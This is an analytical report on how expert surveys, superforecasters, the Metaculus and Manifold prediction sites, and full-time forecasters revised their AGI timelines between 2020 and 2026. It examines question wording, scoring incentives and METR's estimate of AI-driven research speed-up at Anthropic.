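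Because of the closing date, these figures are a useful record of opinion before ChatGPT, but the participants had already seen the language models of spring 2022. Some teams wrote that progress had recently been faster than predicted and that other forecasters had moved their dates earlier. Others replied that this argument gave too much weight to the last few years. They still disagreed after four months of discussion. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38% during the tournament, while that of the AI specialists' dates grew by 35%. There were only nine specialists, so one or two people could have caused the increase.

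The organisers then sent participants a follow-up survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023. It doesn't show how the same people reacted to ChatGPT, because the organisers had changed the question. They now defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally deep transformation of the economy, and the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of this by 2070. That forecast looks much more sceptical than the October median of 2060, probably because the milestone was harder and the follow-up offered no reward for accuracy, rather than because superforecasters changed their minds as ChatGPT spread.

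Even within the follow-up survey, answers conflicted. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. Their median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year was 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. If all 78 respondents had been consistent, the median for the longer period could not have been lower. To measure whether the same people changed their minds, researchers therefore also need to ask them the same question each time.

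### Who sits on the LEAP panel

The institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to meet both conditions. It planned to survey the panel every month for at least three years and to start repeating earlier questions in the second year. By November 2025, 339 experts had taken part, alongside superforecasters and members of the American public.

Murphy and colleagues recruited experts from four fields. For computer science, they looked for the most cited researchers and the writers of the top-rated papers at leading conferences. They chose economists by their citations on AI and technology, their place on an established panel of economists, or their attendance at conferences on the economics of AI. They recruited industry staff from contributors to the strongest models and employees of well-funded AI companies, and policy researchers from the institutions that lead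 the debate. They also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI and accepted recommendations from other invitees.

This group is broader than the conference authors whom AI Impacts surveys, and it includes company researchers who may publish little. But only 57 of the 1,640 people listed from industry joined, and 61 of the 719 from computer science. Murphy and colleagues report that giving extra weight to underrepresented kinds of people left their main conclusions unchanged. Weighting can correct for characteristics the team could observe, such as a person's field, but not for an unusual interest in the future of AI.

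In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Participants explain their answers in writing, and the institute ties part of their pay to accuracy. Under its scoring rules, forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

### Nine months of change

The institute repeated a question for the first time in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, about nine months after Wave 1. The question was about AI's impact on society by 2040, measured on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Participants divided 100% of probability among the levels, and each person's expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities.

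The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, and gives figures for the public as well:

| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
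| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level produces a rise of 0.20. Most of the experts' movement seems to have been into level 8. The share who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Across all the experts in each wave, matched or not, the average chance given to level 9 or above rose only from 32% to 35%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 in 2025 and level 8 in 2026.

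Individual forecasts changed more than the averages suggest, and in both directions. While 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The institute could see these individual changes only because it surveyed the same people each time.

Some of this movement must be noise. If the individual changes roughly followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 0.9, since 74% of them were within one point. The institute had originally invited 67 superforecasters, so around 200 of the 264 were probably experts. Chance alone would typically shift the experts' average by about 0.06 points and the superforecasters' by 0.11 or slightly more. Both groups' increases were around three times those amounts, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

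It is harder to tell what caused these changes. Coding agents improved a great deal between the two waves, which would have been a good reason to expect more from AI. But the Forecasting Research Institute also publishes its results, so members can compare their forecasts with other people's. Superforecasters started 0.36 points below the experts and finished 0.17 points below, as one would expect if some of them had adjusted towards the experts' view. Imitation cannot easily explain why the experts rose too, since both other groups were below them. The gap may instead have narrowed because superforecasters had more to correct. Todd found that they had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had, though the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert's forecast was also too low on a hard coding test.

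These results don't show how far participants' expected dates moved, because the question fixed the year at 2040 and asked how large the impact would be. A higher answer could mean that a participant expected powerful AI sooner, or expected the same AI to matter more. The nine months also came long after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Neither the tournament nor LEAP asked the same people the same question before and after those releases, so neither can confirm that the 13-year shift in the AI Impacts survey came from researchers changing their minds.

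### The AGI medians

Wave 8 also included a question about AGI. LEAP defined AGI as a commercially available system that, judged by 2025 standards, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members would agree that such a system exists. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave a probability of 80%, with a year of 2047.

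The 2050 figure assumes that the panel reaches agreement this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it won't. An expert who holds the median view on both questions gives only a 0.8 × 50% = 40% chance by 2050. For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%, which happens about halfway between 2050 and 2065. The experts' median date is therefore closer to 2057. This is approximate, since the people at the middle of one question may not be at the middle of the other.

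These figures are not directly comparable with those of the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters' date is 13 years earlier than in the tournament (2047 instead of 2060) and the experts' is four years later (2050 instead of 2046), but the questions were different. The tournament's advanced AI had to pass four tests, one of them a video game, while LEAP's AGI has to beat strong professionals in every office occupation. The 2022 dates also did not depend on the milestone arriving before 2100. The expert groups differed too, since the tournament included specialists in nuclear and biological risk and LEAP includes many economists.

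Another question from the tournament is a somewhat better match for LEAP's because it also relied on human judgement instead of a list of tests. It was about the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

| | 2022: Bostrom affirms AGI | 2026: most of the LEAP panel agrees AGI exists |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by about 2050 | 20.5% | 40% (by 2047) |
| Experts, by 2050 | 45.5% | 40% |
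| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 74.8% | 80% |
| Experts, by 2100 | 85% | 80% |

The 40% figures come from multiplying the two LEAP medians. On this comparison, the superforecasters' probability for mid-century roughly doubled and the experts' hardly changed, so the two groups ended up with the same probability. Superforecasters also changed their forecasts more than experts did in the matched panel, which makes the pattern more believable. But only 12 to 15 experts answered the 2022 question, and persuading one philosopher may be easier or harder than persuading half of a large panel.

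The panel's median expert expected that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Its median superforecaster expected this by 2028. These dates are roughly two decades earlier than the panel's AGI dates, so the panelists evidently did not believe that success in software would quickly carry over to every other office job.

### The dispute over question wording

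LEAP's AGI question depends on what other panelists will think, and answers to an earlier question of that kind were misreported. Wave 1 described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. In November 2025 Murphy and colleagues reported the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that it would happen.

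A forecaster who writes as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why these are different questions. Take a panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and who thinks 86% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% will choose it if it does not. The share to expect is

0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

LEAP scores such answers by squared error, so the best answer is 35%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. A panelist with the same belief could therefore answer 20%, 23% or 35%, depending on the scoring rule and how they read the question.

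The same assumptions about the panel also imply that someone who did the full calculation and answered 23% would believe there was only about a 5% chance of rapid progress. Few panelists probably did the calculation, because the question ran to three and a half pages, most of it describing the scenarios. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Nobody knows how many others answered the simpler question instead, so we cannot safely treat the 23% as what experts believed.

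The institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, while anyone can count a vote and reward those who predicted it. Ezra Karger, one of the project's leaders, added that a panelist who will always call progress rapid can still usefully predict what colleagues will say. He also pointed out that several pieces of evidence support each of the paper's main findings. titotal accepted this last point but proposed also asking each person for their own probability. That seems right, because an answer about the panel depends on beliefs about both AI and the panelists, and a second question could separate the two.

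Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious. It included household robots that can load and unload a dishwasher in some homes, which many forecasters did not expect by 2030. Panelists who doubted this had no slower option, though they could still pick the slow scenario as the closest match. By late 2026 the objection was stronger for robots than for software, where agents were already finishing large jobs.

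The AGI question in Wave 8 improved on the earlier design by asking for a probability, but the event it asks about is still the panel's judgment, namely that a majority will agree AGI has arrived. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it should answer 2050. A footnote in the institute's announcement also describes the milestone as beating "top human performance", a higher standard than the 90th percentile in the full definition.

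Two later waves used the scenarios differently, asking participants to assume slow or rapid progress up to 2030 and forecast the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. The median expert gave a 1% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress was slow, and a 5% chance if it was rapid. Wave 10, in June and July, took the same approach to health, growth and life satisfaction. These answers show how much panelists think depends on the speed of AI progress, but not how likely they think either speed is.

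### What economists expected

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It asked respondents directly for their own probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, which LEAP had not asked for. The fieldwork began before the LEAP paper came out, so the wording was not a response to the criticism of that paper.

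In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that would take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The average economist gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61.4%, leaving 38.6% for the slow one. In LEAP's first wave, the average expert expected 28% of panelists to choose slow progress. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a probability and the second is a predicted share of votes, so the gap doesn't show that economists were more cautious. Within LEAP, where everyone answered the same questions, economists and computer scientists gave similar forecasts.

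Economists could expect large advances in AI without expecting the economy to change much. In every group, the median forecast for annual American economic growth was 2.5%, compared with about 2% in typical official and private medium-term forecasts. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% by 2050. LEAP's experts gave a higher median forecast for that scenario, 5% growth across the advanced economies in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

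Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. An economist who expects companies to adopt the technology slowly, or other parts of the economy to hold growth back, could therefore move their AI timeline a decade earlier and barely change their growth forecast. Inferring economists' timelines from their growth forecasts would miss such a revision, but asking the same economists again for their probabilities of the three scenarios would reveal it.

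## How fast did forecasting platforms move?

Metaculus, a forecasting website that anyone can join, has had questions open since 2020 on when weak AGI and strong AGI will arrive. The median forecast for each moved earlier by well over a decade in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and moved earlier again by spring 2023. Over the next three years, neither median changed much on balance.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

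Forecasters on Metaculus answer a question about a date by drawing a probability curve over future years, which they can change at any time until the question closes. Metaculus combines the curves and displays the median of the result, leaving out forecasts by bots unless a user asks for them. A forecast counts until the forecaster changes or withdraws it, but its weight falls as other people make newer forecasts.

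The loss is steep. Metaculus numbers the standing forecasts from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest and gives each a weight in proportion to

w(n) = e^√n.

The weak AGI question had roughly 1,700 forecasters in 2025. With that many, the 55 or so who forecast most recently carry half the total weight, and the most recent 180 carry 90%. The displayed date can therefore respond to an event within days, even if most participants never return to the site. It mainly reflects recent forecasters, who may pay unusual attention to AI news.

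### What settles the two questions

Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the weak AGI question, opened on 18 January 2020. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the strong AGI question, opened on 23 August that year. Each question requires a single system to pass four tests.

| | Weak AGI | Strong AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
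| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense decides what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad question-and-answer test |
| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one answer each |
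| Game or physical task | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent, from written instructions |

The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its own answers. This rules out a bundle of separate programs, one for each test.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies another site's strong AGI question, can be settled in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that passes every test, its developers can state confidently and credibly that it would, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. The question uses the date the system becomes public, so a company could have such a system for months before then.

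### The medians from 2020 to 2026

News articles, forum posts and archived question pages record old values. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives both medians shortly after GPT-4's release and about a year earlier. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported slightly different values on 24 March 2023, so the tables show a range for that spring. The weak AGI figures for August 2020 and October 2021 are approximate readings from a chart. Where a source gives only a year, the calculations use the middle of that year.

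**Weak AGI**

| Date of forecast | Median date | Remaining time | Date shift since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 years | |
| August 2020 | about 2032 | 12 years | 18 years earlier |
| October 2021 | about 2047 | 26 years | 15 years later |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | 21 years | 5 years earlier |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 5.7 years | 14 years earlier |
| Spring 2023 | mid-2025 to January 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2.5 to 3 years earlier |
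| 21 December 2024 | December 2026 | 2.0 years | 1 to 1.5 years later |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | 1.6 years | 4 months later |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | 2.0 years | 6 months later |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | 2.1 years | 6 months later |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | 2.0 years | 2 months later |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | about 1 year | 10 months earlier |

**Strong AGI**

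| Date of forecast | Median date | Remaining time | Date shift since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | 50 years | |
| Early 2022 | mid-2057 | 35 years | 13 years earlier |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 18 years | 17 years earlier |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 to about 2033 | 8.5 to 10 years | 7 to 9 years earlier |
| 22 December 2024 | January 2032 | 7.0 years | little change |
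| 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 years | 21 months earlier |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 years | 3 years later |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 years | 2 months earlier |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 years | 7 months earlier |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | 6.6 years | 5 months later |
| Between July and October 2026 | November 2030 | 4 to 4.3 years | 27 months earlier |

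In 2020, the median forecast for strong AGI was 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The February and March 2026 values come from Longterm Wiki, which keeps copies of the pages its articles cite.

Differences of a few months between neighbouring rows mean little. The strong AGI date moved by seven months in 17 days of early 2026, although the weak AGI date on Metaculus moved by only two weeks between 18 July and 31 August 2025. The size of a shift can also depend on the starting day. 80,000 Hours describes the strong AGI median of February 2026 as two years later than a year before. It was three years later than on 22 February 2025, but only 15 months later than the value Metaculus showed two months before that date.

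### How much of the fall came before ChatGPT

Measured in calendar years, most of the shift came before ChatGPT's release. Between early 2022 and spring 2023, the weak AGI date moved about 17 years earlier, and 14 of those years came by 31 October 2022, a month before the release. The strong AGI date moved about 25 years earlier, 17 of them by the same day. The chart is too noisy to show which month the fall began, but PaLM and Chinchilla appeared in the middle of the period and are the most likely cause. The HLMI date in AI Impacts' summer 2022 survey, however, had hardly moved.

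For strong AGI, forecasters cut the remaining time by about the same proportion before and after ChatGPT's release, although the earlier cut was larger in years. If the forecast date had stayed at mid-2057, 35 years would have remained on 31 October 2022. The actual figure was 18, about half as many. Over the next five months, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, forecasters cut the remaining time by a further 42% to 50%. For weak AGI, they cut it by 72% before ChatGPT and by roughly half afterwards, so the earlier cut was larger both in years and as a proportion.

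Some of the 2022 fall in the weak AGI date only reversed an earlier rise. The date had dropped to about 2032 in the months after GPT-3, then rose by 15 years when no comparable release followed. The net change from August 2020 to October 2022 was four years. Forecasters on the site seem to have drawn a strong conclusion from GPT-3 and then abandoned it. However, the starting point of 2050 is not very reliable, because only about 20 people had forecast by early 2020, compared with 747 in 2023, according to The Decoder.

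### Why the weak AGI date returned to 2028

In March 2026 the weak AGI median was April 2028, about the same as in October 2022, so the remaining time had fallen from 5.7 years to 2.1. Over the same period, AI went from writing short passages of code to finishing large software jobs. Someone who compared only these two forecasts would conclude that nothing surprising had happened.

Between the two days, the median dropped to 2025 or the start of 2026 after GPT-4, then moved later by almost a year per year. At every recorded date from spring 2023 to June 2026, the median forecast put weak AGI between one and a half and three years away. A median that stays two years away corresponds to a constant 29% chance each year that the question settles. At that rate, the chance of reaching June 2026 from spring 2023 without a settlement was about one in three, so the forecasts were not absurd. But a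 constant chance is a better fit for an event that depends on someone deciding to run a test than for one that depends on steady technical progress.

The tests support this reading. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote that leading models had met all the weak AGI conditions except the Atari game, according to Blockchain News. That may be too generous about the Loebner condition, a Turing test that Metaculus' administrators take to mean an adversarial test by reasonably well-informed judges. The SAT condition is flawed because it allows no more than ten SAT papers in a model's training data. Companies train language models on much of the public web, where old SAT papers are easy to find, so a model could far exceed the required mathematical ability and still break the limit.

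The game alone does not explain the delay. In November 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) had a median of April 2026 for learning the game in under 30 minutes. The weak AGI question allows up to 100 hours for this, yet its median was about a year and a half later. Different people answered the two questions, and only 62 answered the one about the game. Still, the gap suggests forecasters doubted that one system would pass every test, or that anyone would bother to demonstrate it. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on no, citing the game and the unified-system requirement.

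### The model car and the strong AGI date

Unlike the weak AGI date, the median date for strong AGI was about eight years earlier in March 2026 than in October 2022. That entire shift had happened by spring 2023. As coding agents rose in late 2025 and early 2026, the median stayed between September 2032 and June 2033.

80,000 Hours argues that the definition is too strict in some ways and too loose in others. A system that could do most remote office jobs would still fail if it could not assemble a model car, and robotics lags behind other abilities. Yet none of the four tests requires a system to work independently for long periods or to have new scientific ideas. In a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put a 76% chance on the market's creator not wanting to call the system that settles the Metaculus question AGI, though only seven people had traded.

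Metaculus also asks forecasters how many months will separate weak AGI from the first superintelligent AI. In October 2025 the median answer was 32.8. Adding this to the weak AGI median of October 2027 gives superintelligence in July 2030, three years before the strong AGI median of June 2033. With the most recent values, the sum is January 2030 (September 2027 plus 28.1 months), only ten months before the strong AGI median of November 2030. Medians do not add exactly, and the true combined date would be somewhat later if the waits have long tails. Only a few hundred people answered the superintelligence question. Taken at face value, the forecasts put superintelligence before any AI assembles the Ferrari, probably because the strong AGI date depends partly on progress in robotics and on some laboratory being willing to stage the demonstration.

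The model car makes the question a poor detector of progress in software and mathematics, but the forecast dates still moved. Between 22 December 2024, two days after OpenAI announced o3, and 22 February 2025, the median moved 21 months earlier. The upper quartile, the date by which the combined forecast gave a 75% chance, moved further, from April 2043 to April 2038. The upper quartile again moved further than the median in the second half of 2026, going from June 2041 to October 2036 while the median went from February 2033 to November 2030.

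It is unclear whether the 2026 revision reflects the autumn's mathematical results, because the page that shows it could date from July or October. July is more likely, which would put the revision before OpenAI's announcement of 6 October. The page gives 23 September 2026 as the lower quartile for weak AGI, so an October date would mean that a quarter of the combined probability lay on days that had already passed. Stale forecasts can produce that. Either way, within about four months, forecasters cut their estimate of the time left until strong AGI by about a third from the value Metaculus showed on 20 June.

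### Who was forecasting

The platform does not follow a fixed group of people, so, as with the AI Impacts survey, a change in its median may come partly from new forecasters rather than from people changing their minds. On the strong AGI question, the number of forecasters rose from 1,437 to 1,499 during the two months when the median moved 21 months earlier. Recent forecasts count so heavily that those 62 newcomers could have held more than half the total weight in February if nobody else had revised. Existing members surely did revise after o3, so the newcomers' actual share was smaller, but the displayed median doesn't show how much of the shift came from each group.

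People also choose which questions to answer, and 80,000 Hours thinks that those who forecast AGI on Metaculus are unusually interested in AI. A comparison with the 2022 tournament is consistent with this. On the day the tournament's forecasts closed, its superforecasters' median was 2060 for a system that would pass a similar list of tests, with playing *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of assembling a model car, while Metaculus' median for strong AGI was 2040.

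Forecasters who are interested in AI may also know more about it, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records on Metaculus and elsewhere, had a median of about 2043 in January 2023. Its members had spent much more time on AI than most tournament superforecasters. Their median was close to Metaculus's, and developments since then have fit 2040 better than 2060.

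### Weak rewards and uncertain accuracy

Metaculus participants stake no money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists what motivates them instead: yearly leaderboards, medals, tournament prizes, and the wish to be right and to contribute to a public resource. The scoring rewards honest forecasts, but only very slightly on the AGI questions.

The reason is that both questions stay open until about the year 2200. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site averages a forecaster's score over a question's whole scheduled life, and if the question settles early, every remaining day counts as zero. Suppose weak AGI arrives in January 2030, ten years into the question's scheduled 180 years. A forecaster who had held the best possible forecast since the first day would earn the top score of 183 for one-eighteenth of the time, for an average of about 10 points. The median score on an ordinary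 question about a date or a quantity is 14.

The rule stops forecasters from gaining points by exaggerating the chance of an early event and lowering their number later. But forecasters who want points would do better to spend their time predicting next month's inflation figure than revising an AGI forecast. Those who do revise probably do so out of interest in the subject, which further skews the group of active forecasters toward enthusiasts.

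The site's forecasts are generally accurate. The company says its combined forecast beat 99.5% of participants in a large public contest in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* expresses doubt that such accuracy on short-term, well-specified questions carries over to a distant and disputed milestone like AGI.

The record on AI questions partly supports that doubt. In the discussion under Leong's post, Vasco Grilo compared Brier scores, which average the squared error of probabilities. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A year before questions settled, the combined forecast had scored 0.145 across all subjects but 0.254 on AI, slightly worse than that baseline. Only 13 AI questions had run long enough to count, so a few surprises could have caused this. A second Metaculus forecast, which gave more weight to people with better records,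 scored 0.107 on the same 13 questions. The site retired it in November 2024. Another commenter, Guy Raveh, argued that the AGI dates carry no information. Gabriel Mukobi replied that they are rough averages of what informed people think and are useful for seeing how opinion changes. Tracking those changes requires much less accuracy than measuring the opinion itself.

### The same question on Manifold

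Manifold is a prediction market, where people bet play money on outcomes and the prices imply probabilities. Its copy of the strong AGI question uses the same four tests and the same rules, so any difference in the dates must come from the participants, the incentives or the method of calculation.

Manifold's expected year was 2036.04 in both April and December 2025, and 2036.38 in April 2026. Metaculus' median shifted to a date three years later during much of the same period. Manifold's market had only 23 traders, and a figure unchanged to the second decimal place suggests that hardly any of them traded, so its stability doesn't show that their views were steadier than those of Metaculus forecasters.

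The two sites also display different averages, a mean on Manifold and a median on Metaculus. A small chance of arrival near 2100, the end of the Manifold market's range, pulls the mean later without affecting the median much. Even if participants on both sites agreed, this difference alone could produce the gap of three or four years between Manifold's 2036 and Metaculus' 2032 or 2033.

Having more traders did not make Manifold's *AGI When?* market more reliable. The market concerns a demanding Turing test, so it cannot serve as a direct comparison. In April 2025 it had about 1,100 traders and an expected year of 2031, but in May 2026 it showed 2046. No other forecast from those months moved later by anywhere near 15 years. The market's range ends in 2050, and a mean so close to that limit would require traders to think an earlier arrival very unlikely. A better explanation is that a few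 large bets moved the price and nobody found it worth correcting, since doing so ties up play money until the market settles, perhaps for years. On Metaculus, a forecaster can disagree without staking anything. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, also shows the Metaculus community moving later during 2025, but by a few years, in line with several individual forecasters.

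## Why did full-time forecasters change direction twice?

Full-time AI forecasters shortened their timelines until early 2025, lengthened them later that year and shortened them again in 2026. They publish their reasons and can respond to news within days, which makes them a useful comparison for slower institutions. They lengthened their timelines in 2025 because of disappointing results from coding agents and a new forecasting model that assumed less help from AI in AI research. In 2026 the agents improved quickly, and in November an outside study estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic far more than the model had assumed.

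### Fifteen forecasters

In spring 2026 FutureSearch charted the AI timelines of fifteen forecasters who had each published at least two precise forecasts. They included Kokotajlo and Lifland, several other researchers, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the Metaculus community. The milestone was AI that can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though this definition was "a bit of a stretch" for some of the fifteen.

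Most full-time forecasters moved their timelines earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community all moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised their timeline between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

The fifteen forecasters did not all form their opinions independently. Kokotajlo, for example, partly defers to two others on the list, Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, on how fast AI's help with coding is growing. FutureSearch also rounded the forecasts to four dates, so the chart cannot show who moved first.

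A good forecaster can change direction. Forecasters who use all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go, because any change they can foresee should already be in the forecast. FutureSearch's writer made this point in April, but admitted to having a fair idea which way the next revision would go.

### *AI 2027* and the later dates of 2025

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how an imaginary company might build superhuman AI within about two and a half years. They drew on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Their single most likely year was 2027, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, a year later than his median in January.

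By that summer, coding results were falling behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The forum user tdko pointed out that GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks with 80% success, while the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of the year. On SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, the best score was about 75%, while the scenario projected 85% for the end of that month. tdko considered the 25-minute result strong evidence against a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling of task length takes less time than the one before.

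In December the group replaced its forecasting model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how far AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding. That estimate affects every later date, because AI that speeds up research brings the next model sooner, and that model speeds up research further. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved to December 2030.

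### How the model produces a date

The AI Futures Model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with better methods that get more out of it. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. They then simulate how effective compute grows, including AI's contribution to research, and note when it reaches that level. Repeating the simulation with different settings gives a range of dates.

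At first they set the requirement using METR's time horizons. Stripped to its simplest form, the calculation is

months until the milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon).

Suppose the best model completes one-hour tasks with 80% success, and an Automated Coder must complete tasks that take three working years, or about 6,000 hours. The length of tasks the model can complete must then double 12.6 times. At 5.5 months per doubling, that takes five years and nine months. If the requirement is one working year and the doubling time is four months, it takes three years and eight months.

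AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo made these two changes to his settings in the April 2026 revision. He relaxed the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He shortened the doubling time partly because of new models and partly because METR had added longer tasks to its test and removed flawed ones. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the new rate of growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Some of the April revision therefore corrected the group's view of past progress. Its forecasters also gave a little weight to company researchers who had kept predicting early automation.

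| Published in 2026 | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main evidence named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Automated Coder | late 2029 → mid 2028 | early 2032 → mid 2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 16 August | Automated Coder | mid 2028 → November 2027 | mid 2030 → January 2030 | Coding speed-up; AI company revenue |
| 10 November | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | about the end of 2028 → 2027 | after January 2030 → 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

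Time horizons have a serious weakness for this purpose, which is that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite number is right. In August Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other methods, based on company revenue and on coding speed-up, the factor by which AI makes software engineers faster. They preferred coding speed-up. A factor of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder:

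5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which from August 2026 leads to May 2028. His overall median was six months earlier.

The group said its timelines had shortened only slightly. That was fair for Lifland, but Kokotajlo's revision removed about a third of the time he had thought was left, nearly as much as in April. Their forecasts differed most at the late end. Their dates for a 10% chance were five months apart, but Kokotajlo's date for a 90% chance was April 2030 and Lifland's was October 2070.

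All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. But the methods differed only in how they set the requirement for an Automated Coder. They used the same simulation for everything else, including how much AI would speed up research before that point, so their agreement wasn't evidence that the simulation was right.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published an estimate of that speed-up on 5 November. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

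The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

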